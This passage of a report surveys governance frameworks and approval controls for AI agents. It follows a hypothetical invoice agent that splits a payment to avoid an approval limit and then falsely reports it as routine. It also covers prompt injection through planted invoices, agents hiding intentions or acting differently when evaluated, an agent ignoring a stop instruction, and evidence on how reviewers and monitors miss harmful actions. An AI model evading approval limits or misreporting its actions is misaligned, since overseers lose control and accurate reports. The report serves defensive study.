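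The full wording of the approval control is stricter than its title. It says the approval screen should show what the agent will do, why it chose that action and what might happen as a result, and that the agent must not be able to bypass the mechanism. A company that took the last requirement seriously would look for ways an agent could get around its $10,000 limit, and might well find the split. But the agent probably writes the explanation of its own choice, which raises the same problem as the AI-written explanations that OWASP suggests for reviewers.

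RISK-022 comes closer to intentional misconduct. It describes an agent that deliberately hands tasks to other agents to bypass controls or obscure who was responsible. Its controls include drift alerts, encryption and fixed message formats. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages, and fixed formats make messages easier to check, but neither prevents one agent from sending another a harmful task in the correct format. The entry also wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, which works alone.

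GovTech's rules allow the register to list a risk without a control if nobody knows of an effective one. The development team then has to decide whether the remaining risk is too much to accept. Listing deception this way seems more candid, at least until someone has tested the general controls against it. With five controls beside the alignment entry, a team in a hurry could tick all five without discussing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

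### The national framework and the security addendum

ARC is the most technical of three Singaporean documents on agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms and media regulator, developed the broader Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide. According to LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5 appeared in June 2026, with 18 risks and 94 controls. That total may include repeats, as LatticeFlow's total for ARC does.

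The Model Framework covers decisions made by managers as much as by engineers. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps as assessing risks and limiting agents' powers, keeping people accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and preparing users through transparency and training. The first step includes asking whether an agent suits the job. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* notes that the Model Framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

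The Cyber Security Agency's addendum on securing agentic AI extends the agency's general guidelines on securing AI systems. The agency also gave feedback on ARC, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. At the invoice company, managers would use the Model Framework to decide whether an agent should pay bills and who is responsible for its mistakes. Developers would use ARC to find controls such as the separate payment controller, and the security team would use the addendum to defend against planted invoices. All three groups could miss the split payment, because managers set the limit, developers enforced it correctly and no attacker was involved.

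Approval checkpoints keep people accountable in practice, but they can weaken over time. At the Model Framework's launch, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) warned of automation bias. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes this as over-trusting an automated system because it has been reliable in the past. For example, a manager who has approved 300 correct payments may barely look at the next one.

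A company can watch for this by tracking how often approvers override the agent and how long they take to respond. If the manager rejected none of those 300 payments and spent four seconds on each, he or she probably wasn't checking them. A low override rate alone doesn't show this, because a careful manager would also reject very few requests from a good agent. The company could occasionally insert a fake request with an obvious error to see whether the manager rejects it.

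Neither figure covers payments that never reach the manager, such as the three for $9,000. Response times could still have given a warning. If the agent had submitted the $27,000 payment for approval, the request would have sat unanswered while the manager was away and the deadline approached. An alert about the delay could have brought in a second approver before the agent had a reason to work around the limit.

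### What the capability view gains and loses

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for organising by capability. Many tools do the same thing, and one tool can do many things, so a catalogue with rules for each tool would quickly become long and out of date. Agents with more capabilities can get more scrutiny, which saves effort on simple ones. And people without technical training can understand a risk more easily when it follows from an action. They contrast their approach with security frameworks such as OWASP's, which they consider very complex for developers without a cybersecurity background.

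Organising by capability also helps with failures that involve no attacker, such as the misread invoice. A reader who starts from "it can make payments" is likely to ask how payments could go wrong, and ARC's three failure modes prompt the same question for every capability.

The drawback is that one attack can appear in several places. ARC lists prompt injection separately under websites, computer screens and files, with a related entry under system instructions. An attack on the invoice agent also crosses capabilities, because the text arrives through a file and the harm occurs through a payment. An agent that can both read text from strangers and make payments is riskier than one that can do only one of these. A list organised by attack covers the whole path from the planted text to the lost money, whereas ARC largely leaves the developer to spot such combinations in the residual-risk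 step.

The method also relies on developers knowing what their agent can do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that had no email access but passed on a message through a calendar invitation. Its developer would probably have selected managing data but not communicating with outsiders, which would have removed all the risks and controls for outside communication from the list.

A company also can't learn much from a list of capabilities about what an agent will do under pressure. The invoice agent could split payments at any time, and did so when it faced a deadline and the manager was absent. To anticipate that, the company would have to consider the agent's goal and incentives as well as its capabilities. ARC's entries on planning come closest to covering this, but they concern plans that miss the user's requirements or overlook safety, and the agent's plan met its main requirement.

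### The pilot of ARCvisor

The published trial tested a tool for applying the framework. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web application that automates much of the assessment. The user supplies the agent's code or fills in a form. Language models then suggest which capabilities the agent has and score each risk, and the user reviews and corrects the results. The tool recommends controls for risks above the user's thresholds and provides space to describe any residual risk.

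Staff from governance and engineering teams tried the tool on real agents that their organisation was considering deploying, then filled in a survey. They rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them agreed that it more than halved the time an assessment takes by hand. The survey also asked whether the tool had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks, but the paper gives neither a score for that question nor the number of participants. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the validation limited.

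These results are encouraging about the time assessments take. A security team that can assess an agent in half the time may assess twice as many, including some that might otherwise get no assessment. But one participant reported that the tool had missed a capability of his system. Because the catalogue is organised by capability, missing one can also mean missing the risks and controls listed under it. If the tool overlooked the invoice agent's ability to make payments, the assessment would leave out both the entry on unauthorised transactions and the separate payment controller.

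The survey didn't measure whether the recommended controls stop failures, and Khoo and colleagues say the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically. LatticeFlow AI's listing for ARC has a place for tests that would show whether a system passes or fails each control, but it is still empty, so a company that adopts the framework has to write those tests itself.

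## NIST's control overlays and the Five Eyes guidance

OWASP and GovTech each wrote a new list for agents, while NIST is adapting its existing general catalogue, SP 800-53. The Five Eyes cyber agencies also advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. Both approaches treat an agent as mostly ordinary software, which partly works for the invoice agent.

### How an overlay adapts the catalogue

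Each entry in SP 800-53 has a code, a requirement and a discussion of how to apply it. AC-06, for example, is least privilege. Many requirements have blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to do something. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage.

An overlay customises these controls for one kind of system. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* that an overlay can add, change or remove controls in a baseline and set values that the controls leave open.

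In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of its first AI overlay, for predictive systems such as those that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. The outline adds discussion to 11 controls, mostly advice on how to interpret the existing requirements, which it leaves unchanged. Vulnerability scanning is the only control for which it suggests new values for the blanks. It suggests scanning when the system goes live and after any significant change to the model.

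NIST says the overlays are optional. They are written for organisations that already have a working security programme and have implemented the moderate baseline. A small company whose first serious IT project is an invoice agent would have to do that work before an overlay was much use.

How NIST selects the controls matters more for the invoice agent. According to the outline, NIST matches the attacks in its machine learning taxonomy to controls, notes which of those an organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to the use case. Each adapted control lists the codes of the attacks it addresses. A split payment isn't an attack, so this method gives NIST no reason to choose a control for it. In 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev proposed a method that began with a broader risk assessment. Their sample risks for generative AI are mostly attacks, but they include "misaligned objects",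 presumably meaning objectives.

### What NIST has published for agents

NIST released a concept paper for its overlay project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes single agents as systems that decide and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision, and multi-agent systems as several agents doing this together. According to Digital Health Insights, the concept paper's examples of single agents include coding assistants and enterprise copilots. The invoice agent would also count as a single agent, unless the company had one agent read invoices and another pay them.

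In October 2026, NIST renamed the project COSIS, for "Super Intelligence Systems", because an executive order had required federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The five use cases stayed the same.

The agent overlay still appears to be only a proposal. In January, NIST outlined a series of five reports, with the one on agents last. It aimed to release drafts of the first two by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources." But when NIST updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, the page listed none of these drafts and the use cases were still labelled as proposed. The newest overlay text on the page is the January outline, which mentions AI agents only in passing, as accounts that need limited access.

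On 9 November, NIST (2026) also announced a draft taxonomy with a new index of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts the attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If the agent overlay follows the January method, it will probably start from this taxonomy or its successor, and would then leave out the split payment again. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST blog post, covers the narrower subject of agents' identities.

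A company that doesn't want to wait could use MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, which recommends SP 800-53 controls for threats to AI systems in general. The company could also adapt the controls itself.

### Four controls for the invoice agent

The January outline already applies least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving automated services their own accounts. The invoice agent would have its own login instead of using the accounts clerk's, so an auditor could see which of them made each payment. The company could then limit that account as described earlier, for example by giving it read-only access to the supplier database.

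Boundary protection controls what passes in and out of a system. The outline adapts one version of it to stop attackers from extracting a model's training data. For the invoice agent, the company would instead list the permitted destinations, such as the bank and the mail server, and block everything else. This would stop the agent from following a planted instruction to send suppliers' bank details to an unknown website, though perhaps not from emailing them. The split payment would still go through because the bank is a permitted destination.

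Dual authorisation means that two authorised people must approve an action before it happens. The company decides which actions need it. If it chooses payments above $10,000, the agent can stay under the limit as before. If it chooses *invoices* above $10,000, the agent can't avoid approval this way, because the supplier sets the size of the invoice. This rule still needs software that links every payment to an invoice the agent can't edit. The company would also need deputies for when an approver is unavailable.

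The fourth control, protection of audit records, is SP 800-53's version of the tamper-proof log. It would keep the three $9,000 payments on record whatever the agent did next. It would also protect the agent's own report, even though that report is false.

### Whether an agent counts as an insider

SP 800-53 also has controls for insider threats, meaning harm from people who have legitimate access. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of more than 80 filings, reports that Ericsson called agents "new insiders" in its comments to NIST. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise warned of agents that depart from their authorised purpose while holding valid credentials.

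Insider controls that act on transactions carry over easily to agents. Separation of duties works the same way whether a clerk or an agent requests the payment. Auditors already look for split payments, because human buyers sometimes divide a purchase to stay below an approval limit. A standard check flags several payments to one supplier just under the threshold. The invoice company may already run this check on its staff and only need to include the agent's account. But the finance department usually runs the check, so a security team picking controls from SP 800-53 might not think of it.

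Controls that act on people work poorly for AI agents. Employers screen applicants, train staff to notice warning signs such as resentment or unexplained wealth, and rely to some extent on the fear of dismissal. An agent has no criminal record, debts or job to lose. Testing the model before deployment is the closest equivalent to screening, but it works only if the agent behaves the same in the test as at work. Insider programmes also tend to look for someone acting against the employer, whereas the invoice agent was acting to meet its employer's deadline.

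Agents can cause more widespread harm than human insiders. A dishonest clerk harms one company, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and it could take the same shortcut in all of them. Agents are also easier to study, because a company can record every tool call and rerun the same Friday's work a hundred times to see how often the agent splits the payment.

### Harm that breaks none of the three security goals

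According to the project page, the overlays focus on protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users". In ordinary security usage, confidentiality means that only authorised people see information, integrity means that nobody changes or destroys it improperly, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. An agent that stays within its permissions can violate any of these, but it can also do harm without violating them:

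| What the authorised agent does | Which goal it violates |
|---|---|
| Emails one supplier's bank details to another | Confidentiality |
| Records a $94 invoice as $9,400 | Integrity |
| Deletes emails that the user meant to keep | Integrity and availability |
| Splits $27,000 into three payments of $9,000 | None on a narrow reading: every payment record is accurate |
| Reports that the split payment was routine | None on a narrow reading: nobody tampered with the report |
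| Renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint | None on a narrow reading: the contract is genuine |
| Finds a security flaw and doesn't report it | None at first: the flaw was already there |

The contract example comes from a filing by Docusign, an electronic signature company, that Wallsten and Oh Lam mention. Docusign used it to argue for human review of consequential actions. If the agent had permission to renew contracts, the renewal would be a bad business decision but not a security breach.

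One could read integrity more broadly, since a payment that evades an approval rule is arguably an improper change to the company's accounts. NIST may have had a reading like this in mind when its request for information listed specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose, among possible threats to confidentiality, availability or integrity. The phrase "information and users" may also allow a broader reading, although it is unclear what protecting the integrity of users would mean.

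An auditor can't apply the broad reading without knowing what the company considers improper, and the $10,000 rule as written did not forbid three payments of $9,000. Someone building an overlay on the narrow reading would have no reason to include a rule that adds up payments. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) instead defines an incident by whether an agent's uninstructed actions compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies.

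### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced guidance on agents from six agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The lead author was the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), is more cautious than the lists from OWASP and Singapore. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

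An agent that can send $10,000 without asking does not seem low-risk, so on a strict reading the invoice agent should only prepare payments for a person to send.

The guidance sorts risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario:

| Category | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, stolen or faked identities | An attacker compromises a minor tool, takes over a purchasing agent's access and approves payments |
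| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, out-of-date permission checks, weak separation between systems | A compromised scheduling component lets an attacker reach customer accounts, then billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | Unintended shortcuts, deception, unexpected capabilities, manipulation by attackers | An insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
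| Structural | Failures that spread through linked agents and tools | Agents keep replanning and handing off tasks until they strain the system, then accept each other's false outputs |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, scattered logs, errors that nobody can trace | Several agents share a payment decision and nobody can tell which one caused the mistake |

The behaviour category directly addresses the invoice agent's conduct. It describes agents that technically achieve their goals through loopholes, such as an agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime. It also states that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their true capabilities and intentions, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. But in this category's scenario, a malicious insider gives the agent a harmful instruction. As in OWASP's playbook for T7, the example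 is easier to defend against than the behaviour in the definition.

The five categories don't come with their own controls. ASD's ACSC and its partners arrange more than 100 practices by stage: designing, developing, deploying and operating. A reader worried about deceptive behaviour has to search all four. These practices come closest:

- While developing the agent, use adversarial testing to look for specification gaming, and vary conditions such as the timing of evaluations.
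- Before deployment, write explicit "do-not-do" rules and have a second agent check new tasks against policy.
- During operation, flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, and use several independent monitors to compare its reports with system logs.
- Regularly assess whether the agent can get around safeguards, including human approval.

Comparing the agent's reports with the logs could work well here, because the agent reports one invoice paid and the log shows three payments. A monitor that flags more than one payment per invoice would catch this, although genuine instalments would again cause false alarms. Looking for a gap between intentions and actions would help less, because the agent kept to its stated plan.

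The last practice would be the most useful before any money moved, provided the testers recreated that Friday's pressures. The guidance doesn't specify how many such trials to run or what result is good enough.

ASD's ACSC also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. The invoice company thought its $10,000 limit met this recommendation, but the agent chose the size of each payment and therefore whether the manager would see it.

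### Acting before the tests are reliable

The six agencies warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and capture real conditions only partly, which makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible." They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation. An organisation that followed every testing recommendation would still not know how its agent behaves in difficult conditions.

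The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until practices, evaluations and standards mature. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving the agent more access and autonomy in stages, and taking some back if it fails.

The invoice company could begin with recurring bills under $500, cap the agent's total weekly spending, and hold each payment for a day so that someone could cancel it. These measures don't depend on knowing why the agent might go wrong. If someone checks payments during the hold, they have time to catch a planted instruction, a misread amount or a split payment. The hold also delays payments and adds work for the person who checks them.

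The guidance doesn't discuss one weakness of staged autonomy, which is that the evidence for giving an agent more freedom comes from its record on easy work. An agent that pays 2,000 small bills correctly has had no reason to evade a $10,000 limit, and its first large invoice might arrive the week after the company raises its allowance. The record is good evidence of how often the agent misreads amounts, since that can happen on any bill, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when a rule stands between it and its goal.

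### Familiar controls and unfamiliar assumptions

The case for extending existing controls is mostly about getting organisations to use them. Pillitteri and Vassilev argue that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any software, that many organisations already know SP 800-53, and that NIST already has procedures for assessing its controls. The most common position among the filings in Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup, including those from Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. NIST (2026) also found support for building on existing practices in more than 1,400 comments on its Cyber AI Profile, a related guide.

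This agreement is some evidence that the approach is practical, and familiar controls do address a lot of what goes wrong, including the planted invoice. But many of the commenters already comply with these frameworks or sell products that help others comply, so they were unlikely to ask NIST to start again.

The case against is that most of the old controls judge an action by whether the account has permission, and the invoice agent always had permission. NIST says the threats SP 800-53 addresses include hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and structural failures. An uncompromised agent that gets around a rule doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the company's incident form is designed to record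 who broke in, the security team may close the case because nobody did.

The Five Eyes agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within established frameworks, but they also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always transfer to agents. That seems about right, and most respondents to NIST's request for information would probably agree. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's review of the filings, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found widespread agreement that the fundamental principles remain relevant but need adaptation.

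How far NIST adapts them could matter beyond the federal government. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard, even a voluntary one, to become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. If the agent overlay covers only attacks, a company could follow it fully, lose control of $27,000 through its own agent, and still have a good argument that it took reasonable care.

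NIST can still prevent this without abandoning the catalogue. An overlay may add controls, and the January outline asks for suggested controls that SP 800-53 lacks. One candidate would require every approval limit to apply to the whole transaction, however many steps the agent uses to complete it. An auditor could check this. The control would have no corresponding attack code, so NIST would first have to accept a control that addresses no attack.

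## Permissions and human approval in commercial agents

Even if NIST required approval limits to cover whole transactions, the invoice company would still need software that could apply them. Commercial agents tend to offer a few settings for each tool and prompt a person to approve the next action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares five of these products with 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and developers.

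### From a user's wishes to a rule

Michael and Roesner studied permissions that users set for themselves, because one rule often doesn't suit everyone. If a developer lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, a customer can't use the agent to book through a specialist travel agency. Another customer may not want to share those details with anyone.

They found the 21 systems by starting from well-known papers on agent security and following citations until early June 2026. They kept only concrete systems that let individual users' permissions govern a tool-using agent, which eliminated nine of the first 30. They then labelled each system by how the user states a policy, how the software derives an internal rule from it, and how it enforces that rule while the agent runs.

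Users might set a policy by choosing from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never", writing a sentence in plain English, or writing code. Some systems apply the user's rule exactly as written or translate it by a fixed procedure, while others have an AI model translate it. Five systems don't ask the user for a policy and instead have a model predict one from the task and its context.

Suppose a manager writes, "Ask me before you spend more than $10,000." A model that turns this into a rule has to choose whether the limit applies to each payment or each invoice. If the manager meant each invoice and the model chooses each payment, the software will enforce the wrong rule, and the manager may not find out until the agent splits an invoice into payments small enough to avoid approval.

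### Software, a second model, or an instruction

Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules with ordinary software, which checks each tool call before it runs and always gives the same result for the same call. Nothing the agent writes to justify a call can change that result, but the software checks only the conditions that someone wrote into the rules.

Other systems have a second AI model judge whether an action complies. This model can detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as three suspiciously similar payments, but it can also make mistakes or give different answers to the same question.

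If a rule appears only in the agent's instructions, nothing else checks that the agent follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

The three methods would do different things for the invoice agent:

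| | Planted instruction ($8,000 to a new account) | Misread amount ($9,400 for a $94 invoice) | Split payment (three of $9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Stops it, if the rule allows only accounts in the database | Stops it only if the software can get the right amount elsewhere, such as from a purchase order | Stops it if the limit applies to each invoice, but not if it applies to each payment |
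| A second AI model | May stop it, if the model can look up the supplier's real account | May stop it, if the model also reads the invoice and gets the amount right | May stop it, if the model has all three payments in front of it and knows about the limit |
| An instruction to the agent | Unreliable, because the planted text is an instruction too | No effect: the agent believes the amount is correct | Depends on the wording and on whether the agent obeys |

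None of the 21 systems has a threat model (a statement of what the system should protect against) that covers the split payment. Six have no threat model at all. Ten assume a well-meaning agent that goes wrong because of planted text or its own mistakes, and six guard against outside tools, with some overlap between these groups. Only one treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary.

### What five products let users control

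Michael and Roesner tested the five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set up each one in a clean environment with a new account, granted a few permissions, such as access to Gmail or a folder, and assigned tasks that needed them. They repeated the tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

| Product | What the user could control | What Michael and Roesner found |
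|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders, and permission to delete files | Old sessions kept their permissions, and the app had no way to revoke them |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that needs permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
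| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing in its remote browser | It used Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or automated review for the whole session | Users could not choose automated review for some tools only |

The draft did no harm, but a user who picks "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked first. Claude had apparently inferred permission from the request, and the only way to prevent this was to block the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

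They concluded that these products often force users to choose between constant prompts and automated review that users can barely inspect or control. The settings are also too coarse for the invoice company. A setting for the payment tool can allow payments, block them or require a prompt, but it can't add up the payments on one invoice. The company would have to build that function itself, for example in the separate payment controller that Singapore's catalogue recommends.

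### What people approve and what they miss

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approval prompts, for its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, may only mean that most requests were safe. A better test is to insert an unsafe request and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

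Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Developers working on their own projects might do better, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers got worse during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Fatigue or habit seems a more likely cause. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the same article to announce that automated review would replace prompts by default.

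Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not what it would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

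People can also miss problems because they trust the agent, which is the automation bias that Singapore's government warned about. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that a simulated attacker had compromised. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, 8.6% noticed something unusual. Among the 60 people whose work was interrupted by warnings, 25% did. One participant checked "the first few things" and then trusted the rest. Some people found the warnings reassuring and came to trust the agent more.

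### Giving the reviewer better evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. As with the split payment, each step is permitted and only the combination breaks the rule.

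Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
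| The same facts, with their combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. These volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so a manager who rarely sees an unsafe one would probably do worse.

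Automated reviewers also need good evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it changes and what connections it attempts. A model then decides whether to keep the result or undo it. In a set of coding tasks, this system let through harm in 6.7% of cases, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. When the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%.

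The invoice company can't try out a bank transfer and then undo it. But before sending any money, its software could calculate how much of the invoice would have been paid in total after the next payment, and show the manager that amount.

### Asking people less often

Requiring approval only for actions that are damaging or hard to undo can reduce approval fatigue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy of letting everyday actions run and stopping riskier ones for review.

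Sandboxing can remove most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. There is less evidence that people review the remaining requests well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this claim with a model of reviewers who tire rather than a study of human subjects, although the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

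The weakness is that a harmful action can look low-risk. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's automated review with deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without review. When a command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The invoice agent's $9,000 payments avoided review in much the same way.

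Batching is another option, in which a person approves a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the coding agent Devin as an example. Anthropic's data offers some support for this approach. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans, although many of the rejections may be about design preferences and not safety. A plan also can't cover decisions the agent makes later, so a manager might approve "pay every invoice by Friday" without reviewing the individual payments.

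A company can also set limits in advance, so nobody has to decide in the moment. Yan tested a version of this with 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved every action individually blocked 60% of these, and those with an automated reviewer blocked 54%. People who first wrote their own standing rules blocked about 40%.

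The likely reason is that the rules rarely determined whether an action could go ahead. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and 81% of their rules were "ask". When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Participants may have welcomed some of the extra actions, and the groups were not fully randomised, so this is weak evidence against standing rules in general. It does suggest that a limit works better when it applies without asking the user.

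Firm limits also block legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions a task needs and withhold the rest. One model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. An invoice limit is easier to get right, because the company already knows what it owes.

### Automated review in place of prompts

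Commercial coding agents are increasingly replacing the human reviewer with a second model. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan. Trębacz and colleagues found that automated review in Codex reduced stops for human approval by a factor of about 200 and approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

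The reviewing model in auto mode gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A fast check screens each action that needs review, and a slower check reconsiders any action the first one flags.

The evidence varies a lot with the test:

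| Test of automated review | Result |
|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's 1,053 testers | Blocked 89% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude Code went beyond its instructions | Missed 17% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | Missed 81% of actions that exceeded the user's authorisation |
| 720 prompt injection attempts on Claude models, run by an outside firm | None succeeded |
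| OpenAI's synthetic cases of Codex going too far | Blocked 90.3% |

Ji and colleagues ran their test in April 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements, and chose requests that were hard to judge. But their result fits Anthropic's account of its own misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Consent can be unclear when, for example, a user asks an agent to "clean up" some work, since the user may or may not want it to delete anything.

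Willison (2026), a developer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated review is better than constant approval prompts. He notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. That seems reasonable, since the comparison with human reviewers mainly shows how poor ordinary approval prompts are. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

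A reviewer like Claude Code's might catch some of the invoice agent's failures but would miss others. It would receive three consecutive payment requests for $9,000 each, and might well recognise an attempt to avoid the limit if the user's messages mentioned the limit. But without the invoice or the database's reply, it could not tell that an account number was false or that $9,400 should have been $94.

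Referring difficult cases to a person doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, but people still approved them 46% of the time.

### When the agent describes its own action

Suppose the company lowers its approval limit to $5,000. The agent now asks the manager to approve "$9,000, the first of three agreed instalments". The supplier never agreed to instalments, but the manager doesn't know this and has no reason to object.

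The approval gate is still somewhat useful here. It delays the payment, gives the manager a chance to call the supplier, and leaves a record of a specific false claim. It can also catch an honest mistake, because a manager who knows the supplier may be surprised by a request for $9,400. But if the manager's only evidence is the agent's description, they can't reliably detect deception.

The company can instead take the evidence from records that the agent doesn't control. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs. Its explanations deserve the same caution. Hossain and colleagues built their screens from a record of tool calls and files, not from the agent's account. Their software checks again if the details change after the reviewer has seen them.

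When they used this record to block actions automatically, the number of test runs with harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 for another. The software normally detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when part of the record was missing.

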